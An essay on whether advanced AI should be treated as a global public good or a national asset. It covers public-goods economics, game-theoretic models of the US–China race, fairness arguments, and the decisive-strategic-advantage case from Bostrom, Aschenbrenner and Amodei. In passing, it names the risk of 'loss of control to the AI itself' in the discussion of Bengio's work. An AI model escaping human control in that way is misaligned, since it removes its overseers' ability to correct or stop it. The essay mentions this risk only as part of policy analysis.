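# Is AI a Global Public Good or a Winner-Takes-All National Asset?

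## What it means to call AI a public good or a national asset

Governments, companies and economists disagree about how the world should treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some want all countries to share it, as they came to share basic science. Others think the first country or firm to take the lead will keep it, and want their own side to win. Both attitudes already show in how people get access to AI models. Anyone can download Qwen, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Alibaba cannot take the copies back. Customers can use Claude, from the American company Anthropic, only through an online service, and a government can order such a company to cut off foreigners. Customers abroad have had to consider that risk since a June 2026 US order on Anthropic's models.

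"Public good" has a fairly exact meaning in economics. "National asset" is looser, and here it means a technology whose use and benefits a state tries to reserve for itself and those it approves. People on both sides tend to say that AI *is* one or the other when they are proposing that somebody *treat* it as one. Anyone can check a claim about what a good is by looking at how people use it and whether its owner can keep others out, but a proposal about how to treat it has to be defended by considering who gains, who pays and what might go wrong.

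### Four kinds of goods

Economists usually trace the idea of a public good to Paul Samuelson, who in 1954 described a "collective consumption good" as one where each person's use "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption", a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry. Economists now call such goods non-rival. A theorem is non-rival because one person's use of it does not reduce what is left for others, whereas a grain of rice is rival because only one person can eat it. A public good in this sense need not be good for the public or provided by the state.

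Samuelson's sentence does not mention excluding people. Richard Musgrave, another American economist, added that criterion. A good is excludable if its owner can keep out those who do not pay or do not have approval. Textbooks now define a public good as both non-rival and hard to exclude anyone from. They generally credit Samuelson with the whole definition, but Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, found that Musgrave first joined the two criteria in 1969 and that the familiar two-by-two table dates from a 1973 book Musgrave co-wrote.

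| | Excludable | Hard to exclude anyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a sandwich | Common-pool good: fish in the open sea |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: a film-streaming subscription | Public good: street lighting |

A good's row in the table is less likely to change than its column. Whether use depletes a good depends mostly on the good itself (and on crowding), but whether an owner can keep people from using it depends on technology and law, which change. Anybody with a receiver could listen to the radio until digital broadcasting let stations encrypt their signals. Long and Woolley (2009), in *Global Public Goods*, give examples of change in both directions: file-sharing software weakened music companies' control over recordings, while London's congestion charge put a price on streets that drivers had used for free. Law matters even for a car, which is a private good partly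 because the police pursue thieves.

A global public good is a public good whose benefits reach people in most countries, such as the eradication of a disease. A book for the United Nations Development Programme did much to popularize the phrase. In *Globale öffentliche Güter*, the German edition of the book's summary, its editors Kaul, Grunberg and Stern (1999) looked for goods whose benefits cross borders, generations and population groups. They noted that pure public goods are rare, and they included "impure" ones that have the two properties only in part. A good could qualify as global merely by benefiting more than one group of countries.

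Societies decide whether a good is public, and they have repeatedly moved goods between public and private, according to *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?* (Kaul, Conceição and colleagues, 2003). A companion chapter, *How to Improve the Provision of Global Public Goods* (Kaul, Conceição and colleagues, 2003), calls a good *potentially* public if it is non-rival, non-excludable or both, and public *in fact* if everybody can use it. Schooling is rival and excludable, since a classroom has limited seats and can turn students away, yet most states have made basic schooling free and even compulsory. Commercial knowledge, such as a drug formula, is non-rival, yet patents keep it exclusive. In both cases, policy determines whether the good is public in fact.

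Long and Woolley think the vocabulary of public goods works better as rhetoric than as analysis. Their main complaint is that goods look public only when described abstractly. Everybody can enjoy "health" at once, but a surgeon cannot operate on two patients at the same time, and a hospital can turn people away. The complaint applies fairly well to AI, because the word covers ideas, files, services and data centers.

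### Where the parts of AI fall

Published research is the part of AI that is easiest to classify as a public good. Once a laboratory publishes a training method, any number of engineers can use it, and nobody can take the knowledge back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly classes the idea of a steam engine as a public good and any particular steam engine as a private one. A method that the laboratory keeps secret is also non-rival, but it is excludable for as long as the secret holds.

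A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training and that determine how the model responds. The weights are stored in a file, and copying the file doesn't use it up, so they are non-rival. If the developer posts the file for anyone to download and run (an open-weight model), the weights are close to a public good, but not fully one, because some licences restrict what users may do and users need a machine to run the model. If the developer keeps the file on its own servers, the weights are also excludable, which makes them a club good. The owner therefore decides which kind of good the weights are, but a release is hard to undo. A company can stop releasing new models, but it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

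Most people, though, buy access to a hosted model, sending requests to the company's servers and getting answers back. The company can exclude people for any reason it chooses or the law requires, including nonpayment, conduct and nationality. Access is non-rival while the servers have spare capacity, because one customer's request takes nothing away from the others. Hosted access is then a club good, much like film streaming. At full capacity, customers wait or run into usage limits, and access becomes more like a private good.

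Compute, meaning the chips and machine time used to train and run models, is clearly a private good, because a chip working on one job is not available for another and its owner can deny access to it. Governments can also stop chips at the border with export controls, which are legal limits on selling or giving a technology to foreigners. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), which also examines AI by layers, places the most advanced compute at the far rival end of the scale. The United States and the European Union still run programmes that pool publicly funded machine time for researchers. The chips remain rival and excludable, but governments treat some of them as something to share, as they do schools.

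Training data is non-rival, but only some of it is easily excludable. Text on the open web is, for now, mostly hard to fence off, while access to a hospital's records or a publisher's archive can be restricted. Garrido-Merchán adds that copying a dataset does not diminish it, but curating, documenting and hosting it and defending its licence take scarce people and money. The same is true of open weights, which stay free without maintenance but gradually stop being useful.

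Safety knowledge, such as a reliable test for dangerous behaviour in a model, is in principle a public good once it is published, like other research. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue this in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They treat it separately from the claim that AI itself is a global public good, and note that export restrictions may undercut that claim by creating a means of exclusion. They also point out that some safety research makes models more capable, and some requires very capable models. A government that wants to hold back capabilities therefore has a reason to keep some safety research unpublished too.

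AI as a whole still has no place in the table. People thinking of research papers and downloadable models will find it obvious that AI is a public good, while people thinking of chips will find the idea absurd, and each group may be right about the part it has in mind.

### Two attempts to measure how public AI is

The United Nations uses a related term, "digital public good", which has its own test. Norway, Sierra Leone, the UN children's agency UNICEF and the Indian think tank iSPIRT founded the Digital Public Goods Alliance in 2019 to vet software, data and content. To meet the nine indicators in its standard, an applicant must show relevance to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, an approved open licence, clear ownership, independence from closed components, documentation, a way to extract non-personal data, compliance with privacy and other laws, adherence to open standards, and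 a design that anticipates and prevents harm.

This certificate deliberately differs from the economist's category of public good. A freely downloadable video game might be as non-rival and non-excludable as street lighting and still fail to qualify because it has no bearing on development. An open licence makes a product non-excludable, which is half of the economic definition, and most of the remaining indicators concern benefit, good conduct or upkeep.

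In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a July study for the Asian Development Bank, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined how AI fares under the standard. So far it has fared badly. The registry held 241 certified goods at the start of 2026, but its category for AI systems had only a few submissions. These were under tentative review, with questions about training data and proof of harmlessness still open. In a foreword to the study, Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, wrote that no AI system had yet won formal recognition. Stinckwich and colleagues see three reasons why AI fits the standard poorly. Developers often cannot or will not say where training data came from. Source code alone does not reveal how a model will behave. Most harm arises when somebody deploys a model, long after its release. They recommend grading the openness of each component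 (code, weights, data, documentation) instead of giving a single pass or fail. Their survey had only 37 respondents, so it is weak evidence of world opinion, but the obstacles they describe do not depend on it.

Marwala also distinguishes "open", which describes a system's licence, from "public good", which describes who benefits, though people often confuse the two. An open-weight model is of little use to a ministry with no machines to run it on and no engineers to adapt it.

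Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, call language models "quasi-public goods", which are non-rival but excludable, and the firm decides how much to exclude. In their mathematical model, a firm tightens access until the extra profit it earns today equals what it loses in future users, technology and reputation. They conclude that firms left to themselves will exclude more people than a planner who cared about total welfare would. They also score five models from 0 to 1 on non-rivalry, non-excludability and net benefit to outsiders, and average the three scores. Meta's open-weight Llama ranks first (0.767), followed by Qwen (0.633), Claude (0.537), Google's Gemini (0.520) and ChatGPT (0.383).

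The ranking is less reliable than the idea behind it. Llama and Qwen are both downloadable files, yet Llama scores 1.00 for non-rivalry and Qwen 0.30, because Zhang and Zhang measure that property by usage limits on hosted access and by numbers of users or downloads. Those figures measure crowding on servers, which has little bearing on a file that people run at home. Zhang and Zhang attribute Llama's lead to its benefits for outsiders, but their own scores for those benefits favour Qwen, 0.60 to 0.55. The ranking also depends on their choice to weight the properties equally, and Qwen would overtake Llama if non-excludability counted for about 57 per cent of the total. Their history of OpenAI is more persuasive. Its score on their index fell from 0.86 with GPT-2 in 2019 to 0.37 with GPT-4 in 2023. The exact numbers have the same problems, but the direction is hard to dispute because OpenAI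 published GPT-2's weights and sold access to GPT-4.

### Four terms from the economics of markets

A fixed cost is what a producer pays once, however many customers it serves, and a marginal cost is what it pays to serve one more. If a model costs $100 million to train and a tenth of a cent in machine time per answer, the average answer costs 10.1 cents over a billion answers and 0.11 cents over a trillion. A newcomer with the same technology but fewer customers cannot match that price, so high fixed costs keep rivals out. If the average cost keeps falling until one firm can serve the whole market for less than two or more could, the market is a natural monopoly. In this example, the advantage of size is nearly gone by the trillionth answer, because machine time is then about nine-tenths of the cost, and a competitor of similar size pays it too.

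A contest is winner-takes-all when the leader ends up with nearly all the gains and the rest cannot catch up. Falling average cost can lead to this outcome, and so can a network effect, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as telephones did. Zhang and Zhang describe a similar loop for AI, in which more users yield more data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. A large market share alone does not make a contest winner-takes-all, because rivals may still catch up, and Zhang and Zhang expect rapid technical progress to prevent stable dominance. Strategists use a stronger concept, the decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals permanently.

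Lock-in means that customers stay with a supplier because leaving costs too much, even when something better exists. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economist Paul David used in 1985 to argue that a design adopted early by accident can outlast better ones. A bank that has built and tested its software around one company's model and trained its staff to use it would have to pay for much of that work again to switch. Lock-in does not by itself produce a single winner, since five suppliers could each keep a fifth of the customers for years.

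A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that most of the economy uses and that prompts further invention. Zhang and Zhang say that language models are becoming one. This matters to the dispute because much of the gain from such a technology comes from its use in factories, clinics and offices that had no part in inventing it. A country can therefore benefit a good deal from another country's invention, provided the technology spreads into everyday use, which economists call diffusion.

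### Who will win and who should have access

Predicting whether one firm or country will win at AI does not settle whether states and companies should share access to it. If costs favour a single supplier, a government could protect that firm as a national champion, or it could require the firm to serve every customer at a regulated price, as many governments do with electricity grids. If twenty firms sell models of equal quality, a government could still forbid all of them to sell abroad.

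Kaul and colleagues warn against concluding, as they observe many textbooks do, that the market *ought* to provide a good because it *could* be private. With AI, it is just as tempting to make the reverse mistake and conclude that everyone should have a model's weights because copying them costs almost nothing. Non-rivalry does give that argument some support, because it is wasteful to exclude a person who would benefit without making anyone else worse off. But Long and Woolley cite a remark by the economist Larry Summers that too little knowledge is produced if its producers cannot exclude people, and too few people get to use it if they can.

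A deeper reason is that non-rival means only that one person's use does not reduce the amount available to others. That use can still harm them, since a model that writes software can also help to attack it. The term also ignores the position of a state that values AI mainly for the edge it gives over other states. Such a state loses something when a competitor obtains an identical copy, even though its own copy works exactly as before. Two governments could therefore accept every classification above and still disagree, because one judges AI by what its citizens gain and the other by its lead over other states.

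The forecast of how long a lead will last affects what a state gives up by sharing or withholding its models. If a lead lasts only months, a state that withholds its models loses foreign customers in exchange for a short advantage. A state that shares its models gives away an advantage it can never recover if the lead would have been permanent.

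## The case for treating AI as a global public good

The fullest recent case for sharing AI starts from the forecast that no country's lead will last. Mark Esposito and Terence Tse had already argued for sharing it in 2018, when they wrote in Project Syndicate that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "should be a global public good". They accepted that the first country to finish the race would probably capture most of AI's value. But they still thought national programmes were unwise, because separate data sets could leave algorithms with country-specific biases, proprietary chips could slow invention everywhere, and governments would be bidding for the same few researchers.

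Alvin Wang Graylin rejects the premise that Esposito and Tse granted. He is a technology executive with 35 years in the AI, chip and cybersecurity industries of the United States and China. He makes his argument in two 2026 essays, *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* and *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, which build on his earlier *Beyond Rivalry*. According to Greenwood's (2025) AI-assembled summary of *The Digitalist Papers*, *Beyond Rivalry* proposed that the two countries keep competing in commerce and defence while cooperating on safety, standards, energy and open science.

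### Graylin's argument in seven steps

1. AI has no finish line. Many people in Washington expect the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person, to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Graylin replies that progress is continuous and runs in many directions, so no single threshold makes a country all-powerful. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he added that even a vastly intelligent system would need data, tools and slow physical experiments before it could discover much.

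2. Nobody can keep a lead in software for long. A state can lock up fissile material, but code and know-how leak. Graylin puts the best Chinese models two to three months behind the best American ones, and points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

3. Those who use AI gain more from it than those who build it. As models become interchangeable their prices fall, and the savings go to the firms that deploy them and then to those firms' customers. If AI lets bakeries make ten times as much bread, Graylin reasons, competition will push a $4 loaf towards 40 cents.

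4. The next customers live mostly in poorer countries. Over the next decade two to three billion people will come online for the first time or move to devices that can run AI, mainly in South Asia, Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. Companies and governments that help them get there, with cheap models and local data, will earn more than those that try to dominate from above.

5. Wider prosperity lowers conflict. Graylin expects fewer fragile states, less pressure to migrate and less support for extremists, and says that broad growth has historically gone together with less conflict between great powers.

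6. Misuse and accidents threaten every country. Governments fear reprisals, but terrorists and many criminal hackers do not, so the United States and China both lose if powerful models reach such people.

7. Governments should therefore treat advanced AI as a public good, which for Graylin means governing it jointly and spreading it widely.

The first six steps are factual claims or forecasts that evidence could disprove. The seventh also depends on the value judgement that citizens' gains matter more than a lead over other states. Graylin calls his case hard-headed and self-interested. Governments would not have to sacrifice anything for foreigners, but they would have to stop counting a rival's gain as their own loss.

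He also uses "public good" more loosely than economists do. He treats the two to three billion newcomers as customers, and even a cheap subscription is a club good, because it excludes people who don't pay. His conclusion is about policy, and a government could follow most of it without releasing any model's weights.

Some evidence supports the claim that users gain most. Graylin and two co-authors examined 51 successful business uses of AI and found that firms with the same technology got vastly different results, which they attribute to how the firms organised the work. The median productivity gain was 71 per cent where AI agents worked on their own and called for a human only when they got into difficulty, against 30 per cent where people had to approve the work. But the study covered only successes, and a productivity gain does not show how a firm and its AI supplier divide the money.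 That depends on how many good suppliers there are. Graylin reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $44 billion by May 2026, up from $1 billion at the start of 2025, and says part of the rise came from demand for a tool with "no nearby substitute". He expects the lack of substitutes to be temporary, but the seller has market power while it lasts, so the third step of the argument holds only if the second does.

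The claim that prosperity leads to peace has much weaker support. Graylin cites no study for it, and Europe's economies had been growing and trading with one another for decades before war broke out in 1914.

The danger of misuse is easier to establish, but it does not obviously favour sharing. Graylin himself warns against the spread of "many models we cannot recall" to people whom punishment would not deter. He would keep narrow controls on AI that helps with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. In the interview he also suggested checks on the machines that synthesise viruses and proteins, and hotlines to keep either government from mistaking a terrorist's cyberattack for the other's. Governments could cooperate on all of these measures while keeping the strongest models locked up.

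### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt

Graylin thinks American strategists wrongly treat the contest with China as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept quiet than if both betrayed each other. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* contains a version about nuclear weapons. A country loses 1 by building them, and a country that builds them alone takes 2 from its rival. In the table, the first number in each cell is country A's result and the second is country B's.

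| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by holding back. Building is better for A in both cases, and likewise for B, so both build and get −1, although both would get 0 by holding back. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, begins with a similar model of the United States and China. Cooperation gives the most economic growth, but in a single round the two sabotage each other.

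Graylin objects first that the Prisoner's Dilemma describes one encounter between players who cannot talk, whereas governments watch each other for years and remember. He overstates the theory when he calls tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the other side's last move) mathematically optimal, since no strategy does best against every opponent. But repetition can make cooperation the better choice. If a country builds while its rival holds back, and the rival then builds in every later round, the country gains 1 now and loses 1 in each of those rounds. Holding back is then better if the countries expect, on average, more than one further round, which means that each round has a better than even chance of leading to another.

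A decisive strategic advantage would end the repeated game, because the winner would have no retaliation to fear. People who believe such an advantage is close therefore have little reason to expect repeated play to sustain cooperation. RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner, Moon and Matheny found much the same in a repeated-game model that Greenwood summarises. In their model, cooperation is stable while AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given period and the gains from waiting are high, but it becomes fragile as the expected arrival date nears. Graylin's first objection therefore works only if he is right that the AI race has no finish line.

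His second objection is that the contest looks more like a Stag Hunt, a game that goes back to a parable of Rousseau's. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and it will feed each of them for a month. Either can catch hares alone, enough for a week. A hunter who goes after the stag while the other chases hares comes home with nothing. In weeks of food:

| | B hunts the stag | B hunts hares |
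|---|---|---|
| **A hunts the stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 1 |
| **A hunts hares** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B goes for the stag, A should too, because 4 is more than 1. If B goes for hares, A should too, because 1 is more than 0. The game therefore has two equilibria, both hunting the stag or both hunting hares, and the outcome depends on what each hunter expects the other to do. With these numbers, A doesn't need much trust in B to choose the stag. Hunting the stag is worth, on average, 4 times the probability that B will join in, and hares are worth 1 for certain, so the stag is the better bet when that probability is above a quarter.

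Graylin places the United States in the top right-hand cell, spending enormous sums on the stag, superintelligence, while China collects hares by using adequate models in factories, hospitals and schools. He cites China's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed their sale. He estimated in the interview that they perform about twice as well as Huawei's, and argued that a country sprinting towards AGI would have bought them. But that reluctance would also make sense if China wanted to win a longer race without relying on American suppliers.

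Graylin's recommendation follows from the table. If China hunts hares, the United States raises its payoff from 0 to 1 by hunting hares too, and the two can hunt the stag together later, once they understand how to manage the risks. But hunting hares requires no cooperation. A country can get that payoff by spreading AI through its own clinics and factories while shutting foreigners out entirely. Only the joint stag hunt gives the United States a reason to share anything with China, and Graylin postpones it until both countries know more.

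### If one hunter can catch the stag alone

Graylin's argument depends mostly on the 0 in the top right-hand cell, which his opponents reject. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) article *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) quotes US President Donald Trump telling reporters in July 2026 that "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period". On that view, a lone hunter can bring down the stag and keep all of it.

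In Graylin's example, a small chance of catching the stag alone is enough to change the result. The whole stag is worth eight weeks of food, four for each hunter. If a lone hunter has a one-in-eight chance of catching it, hunting it alone is worth one week on average, the same as hunting hares. Above one in eight, the stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does, and the equilibrium in which both hunt hares disappears. Above one in two, a hunter expects more from going alone than from sharing. These thresholds don't measure anything about AI, but by the same reasoning, a person can reject Graylin's conclusion without thinking a solo victory likely, if the prize is big enough.

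Graylin is also inconsistent about what the stag is. In *Misdiagnosing* it is a superintelligence that would bring permanent dominance, and in the later essay it is safe and aligned AGI, meaning AGI that does what people intend. Two countries could share a safe AGI, but they cannot both permanently dominate each other, so if dominance is the prize, no outcome gives both a payoff of 4. Graylin partly concedes this when he suggests that a repeated Stag Hunt describes the commercial contest and a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma the military one, but the people he wants to persuade worry most about the military contest.

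Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, arrive at the Stag Hunt by a different argument. They observe that AI models are excludable but not strictly rival, and say that some economists call situations of that type stag hunts. However, the type of good does not determine the game. Film streaming is the same type of good, and two streaming services can still drag each other into a ruinous price war, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Babic and Wong make a better case when they describe what countries gain by cooperating, which is partly the avoidance of mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other. No country can prevent a two-sided misunderstanding by itself, so the Stag Hunt fits accidents and misunderstandings well, even if it fits the pursuit of superintelligence badly.

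A stronger reply to people who believe in a decisive lead is to grant their premise. Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. They argue that a race would then raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of damage to liberal democracy, so a country should prefer joint restraint to winning and race only if it expects the other side to. They call this a trust dilemma, also known as a Stag Hunt. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who has written with Graylin, describes how such a war might start. A government that believed its rival was close to AGI might pre-emptively attack the rival's data centres or, in China's case, move against Taiwan, where American companies have their most advanced chips made.

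This argument works only for people who think the dangers are large. A government that expects to control its own AI, and expects its rival to do nothing drastic, will still see a Prisoner's Dilemma. And Katzke and Futerman recommend cooperation to control the development of superintelligence, which might mean that fewer people get access to it.

The same is true of Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner who has done the most to attach the phrase "global public good" to AGI. *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (Bengio, 2024) contradicts the point that matters most to Graylin, because it accepts that whoever controls the first superintelligence may become powerful enough to stop everyone else from building one. Unlike those who therefore want to win, Bengio concludes that no single person, company or government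 should hold such power. He wants a network of non-profit laboratories in different countries under multilateral governance, and a treaty with technical means of verifying compliance. In a slide for a 2025 talk, he wrote that AGI "cannot be managed solely by market forces and national competition".

Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, uses "public good" to mean that AGI should be governed in everyone's interest, not that everyone should be able to download it. He argues that the world is safer when laboratories share some research, such as ways to evaluate risks, but that research that increases capabilities worsens every danger, including chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to the AI itself. Protection from these dangers is a public good in the textbook sense, since one country's safety from a runaway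 AI does not use up another's, and nobody could easily exclude a neighbour from it. Bengio's case for joint control therefore still stands if leads in AI turn out to last, whereas Graylin's case for sharing widely would lose its main support.

### The argument from fairness

Graylin appeals to self-interest, so his argument fails wherever those who share lose more than they gain. Other advocates think people have a claim on AI whether or not others gain by honouring it. Anna Yelizarova makes a fairly careful version of this argument in an essay that Greenwood summarises. She argues that companies build AI from public data and knowledge people accumulated together, and that the disruption it causes will cross borders. She concludes that everyone has a legitimate claim to some of the value it creates, and that payments that stop at national borders would leave most of those people out.

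The claim rests on two separate reasons. One is that people all over the world wrote the text the models learned from. A critic can answer that nobody owes a share of their income to every writer they have read, and that training on a text takes nothing away from its author. Advocates can reply that readers rarely replace the writers they learn from, while a company may sell a model to do the work of the people whose writing trained it. A more awkward problem is that people who have never been online have written almost nothing a model could learn from, so this argument gives the weakest claim to the poorest, including many of the newcomers Graylin has in mind.

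The other reason is exposure to harm, and here poorer countries have the stronger case. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* points out that the chips, the leading models and the revenue belong to a handful of companies in two countries, while the job losses will be global and will fall hardest on economies that export the services AI agents are learning to perform. Poorer countries risk taking part "on the cost side alone". Himanshu Tyagi, cofounder of the AI company Sentient, argues in *If America "Wins" the AI Race, the World Loses* that India, Brazil and Nigeria have as much at stake as the United States and China, and should not have to trust one country to decide for them, however benevolent it is. Sentient stands to gain from the open, decentralised AI that Tyagi recommends, and the laboratories that warn of a race with China stand to gain from government support,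 but these interests do not determine who is right.

People exposed to a harm usually have a claim to compensation or a say in the decision, and any claim contributors may have is to a share of the proceeds. Neither claim gives them an obvious right to a copy of the model's weights.

### Sharing the benefits without sharing the technology

That gap gives defenders of a national lead their best reply to the whole case, because a country can share what AI produces while keeping the AI itself. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something like this in a 2024 essay that The Cairo Review quotes. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, block its adversaries' access to chips and gain military superiority, then offer the benefits of powerful AI to a growing number of countries in return for their support. Patients abroad could get new medicines while the models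 used to find them stayed on American servers.

Some people want the gains shared much more widely than Amodei's coalition would share them, but they also would not release the weights. Yelizarova's proposed fund would hold stakes in AI companies, or tax their profits, and make regular payments to people everywhere, as Alaska pays its residents from a fund built on oil. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests letting foreign governments and citizens buy shares in the companies that build AGI, perhaps separating profit rights from voting rights. According to Greenwood, Bostrom reasons that a rival state with a stake in the venture would have less cause to sabotage it. Even Graylin's newcomers could get most of what he promises them from cheap hosted models.

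Advocates of open models answer that whoever provides such a benefit can also withdraw it. Amodei's offer is conditional, and a country that quarrelled with the coalition could lose access. Tyagi cites the coding company Windsurf, which abruptly lost access to some of Anthropic's Claude models. People who have a model's weights can also modify it much more freely than customers of a hosted service can. Graylin cites the Qwen team's count of more than 180,000 versions derived from its open models.

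Holding a model's weights does not by itself make a country independent, though. A government that owns a copy but rents foreign data centres to run it can still lose its service overnight. One proposal published by Lawfare, for a joint American and Chinese laboratory, goes further than sharing a model. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it for each country, and the two governments would split the computing power for running AI about equally.

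## The case for treating AI as a national asset

People who want their own country to lead in AI usually reject Graylin's premise that every lead is temporary. They think a lead in AI might become permanent, because AI could be the first technology to invent its own successor.

### How a small lead could become decisive

Nick Bostrom gave this idea its usual name, the decisive strategic advantage, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom starts from the premise that an AI system's rate of improvement equals the skilled effort put into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. While people supply the effort, progress depends on how many good researchers there are. Once the system does most of the research needed to improve itself, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. Capability then grows exponentially if the difficulty stays the same, but progress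 stalls if the difficulty rises fast enough.

Bostrom compared the time AI might take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it with the usual gap between rivals. Countries racing for earlier technologies, such as the atomic bomb, tended to finish a few months to a few years apart. If AI made this transition in days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before the runner-up had started. If it took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time.

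Suppose, for illustration, that country A is six months ahead of country B when A's AI becomes good enough to take over AI research and makes it go ten times as fast. When B reaches the same point six months later, A has made five years' worth of progress at the old pace. B then speeds up too and stays six months behind, but those six months now contain five years of progress instead of half a year. To make its lead decisive, A has to use it within those six months, by stopping B or by building things that B cannot match. The tenfold figure is modest compared with the scenario in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), in which 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work at 100 times human speed.

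Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added a military argument in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, he drew on the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would give an equally lopsided advantage. However, the coalition's weapons were already built and its crews trained, whereas new weapons designed by AI would have to be manufactured first. Aschenbrenner expected robots to speed up manufacturing too. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach later reviewed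 his forecasts that had specific dates and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

Dario Amodei has made the same case more recently. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that AI already speeds up Anthropic's work on its next models and might be only one or two years from building the next generation by itself. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he imagined a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on weapons research and 10 million on making drones. He compared a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War.

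### Does the winner keep the gains?

Those who want their country to lead in AI give three reasons, often together: the winner will keep the gains, a hostile state would use a lead to dominate everyone else, and a lead gives a country time to make the technology safe. These reasons support different policies. Someone who cares mainly about the gains may want to sell American chips to everyone, including China, so that the world depends on them. Someone who fears domination will want to keep those chips out of China. A country that wants time for safety must at some point slow its AI development.

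The argument about gains is the most familiar in Washington. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted by Lawfare, the US government argued that whoever builds the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". Hendrycks and colleagues explain how this might work. AI agents that do the work of skilled staff turn capital into labour, so a country's economic power would depend less on its population and more on the quality of its AI and the number of chips available to run it.

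Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, made the main objection in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). He argued that the United States and China are competing to build the best models, to control computing power, to spread their technology and standards abroad, and to put AI into robots, factories and weapons, and that winning one of these contests does not mean winning the others. American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 per cent, yet the two countries' best models are already almost equal at drafting text, translation and routine coding. Kahl thinks China could pull ahead in cheap models and in machinery while the United States keeps the most advanced services. Foreign Affairs subtitled the essay "Neither America Nor China Can Achieve True Tech Dominance", which goes further than Kahl, who called a divided outcome the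 most plausible one.

Those who believe in a decisive lead can reply that Kahl describes today's AI, while their claim is about AI that does its own research. His figures also support their case a little, because automated researchers need compute, and a country with seven times as much could run many more of them.

But a country also has to build what its AI invents. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese industry quoted by the Lowy Institute, takes AI seriously but doubts that it will give one country a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks China might do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck, unless the United States builds more power plants and revives its manufacturing. Aschenbrenner himself noted that China had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. The country with the most compute has the advantage if invention is the slow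 step, but China may have it if production is.

### What a rival might do with a lead, or to prevent one

Amodei worries more about what a dictatorship could do with powerful AI than about who earns the money from it. Today's autocrats need many people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse, which swarms of armed drones would not do. AI could also read a whole population's messages for signs of disloyalty, and tailor propaganda to each person over years. The Chinese Communist Party heads his list of worries because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state, but democracies and AI companies are on the list too. He wants democracies to arm themselves with AI and to ban its use for mass surveillance and propaganda at home.

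Amodei argues that nuclear weapons might not deter a conqueror with powerful AI. The AI might find submarines, disable the satellites that detect launches, or let one country take over another so gradually that no moment would seem to justify a nuclear response. Aschenbrenner imagined millions of mouse-sized drones sabotaging an enemy's arsenal. These scenarios are speculative, and Amodei grants that they may prove impossible, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that. An adviser to the Chinese government would have to reason the same way about an American lead.

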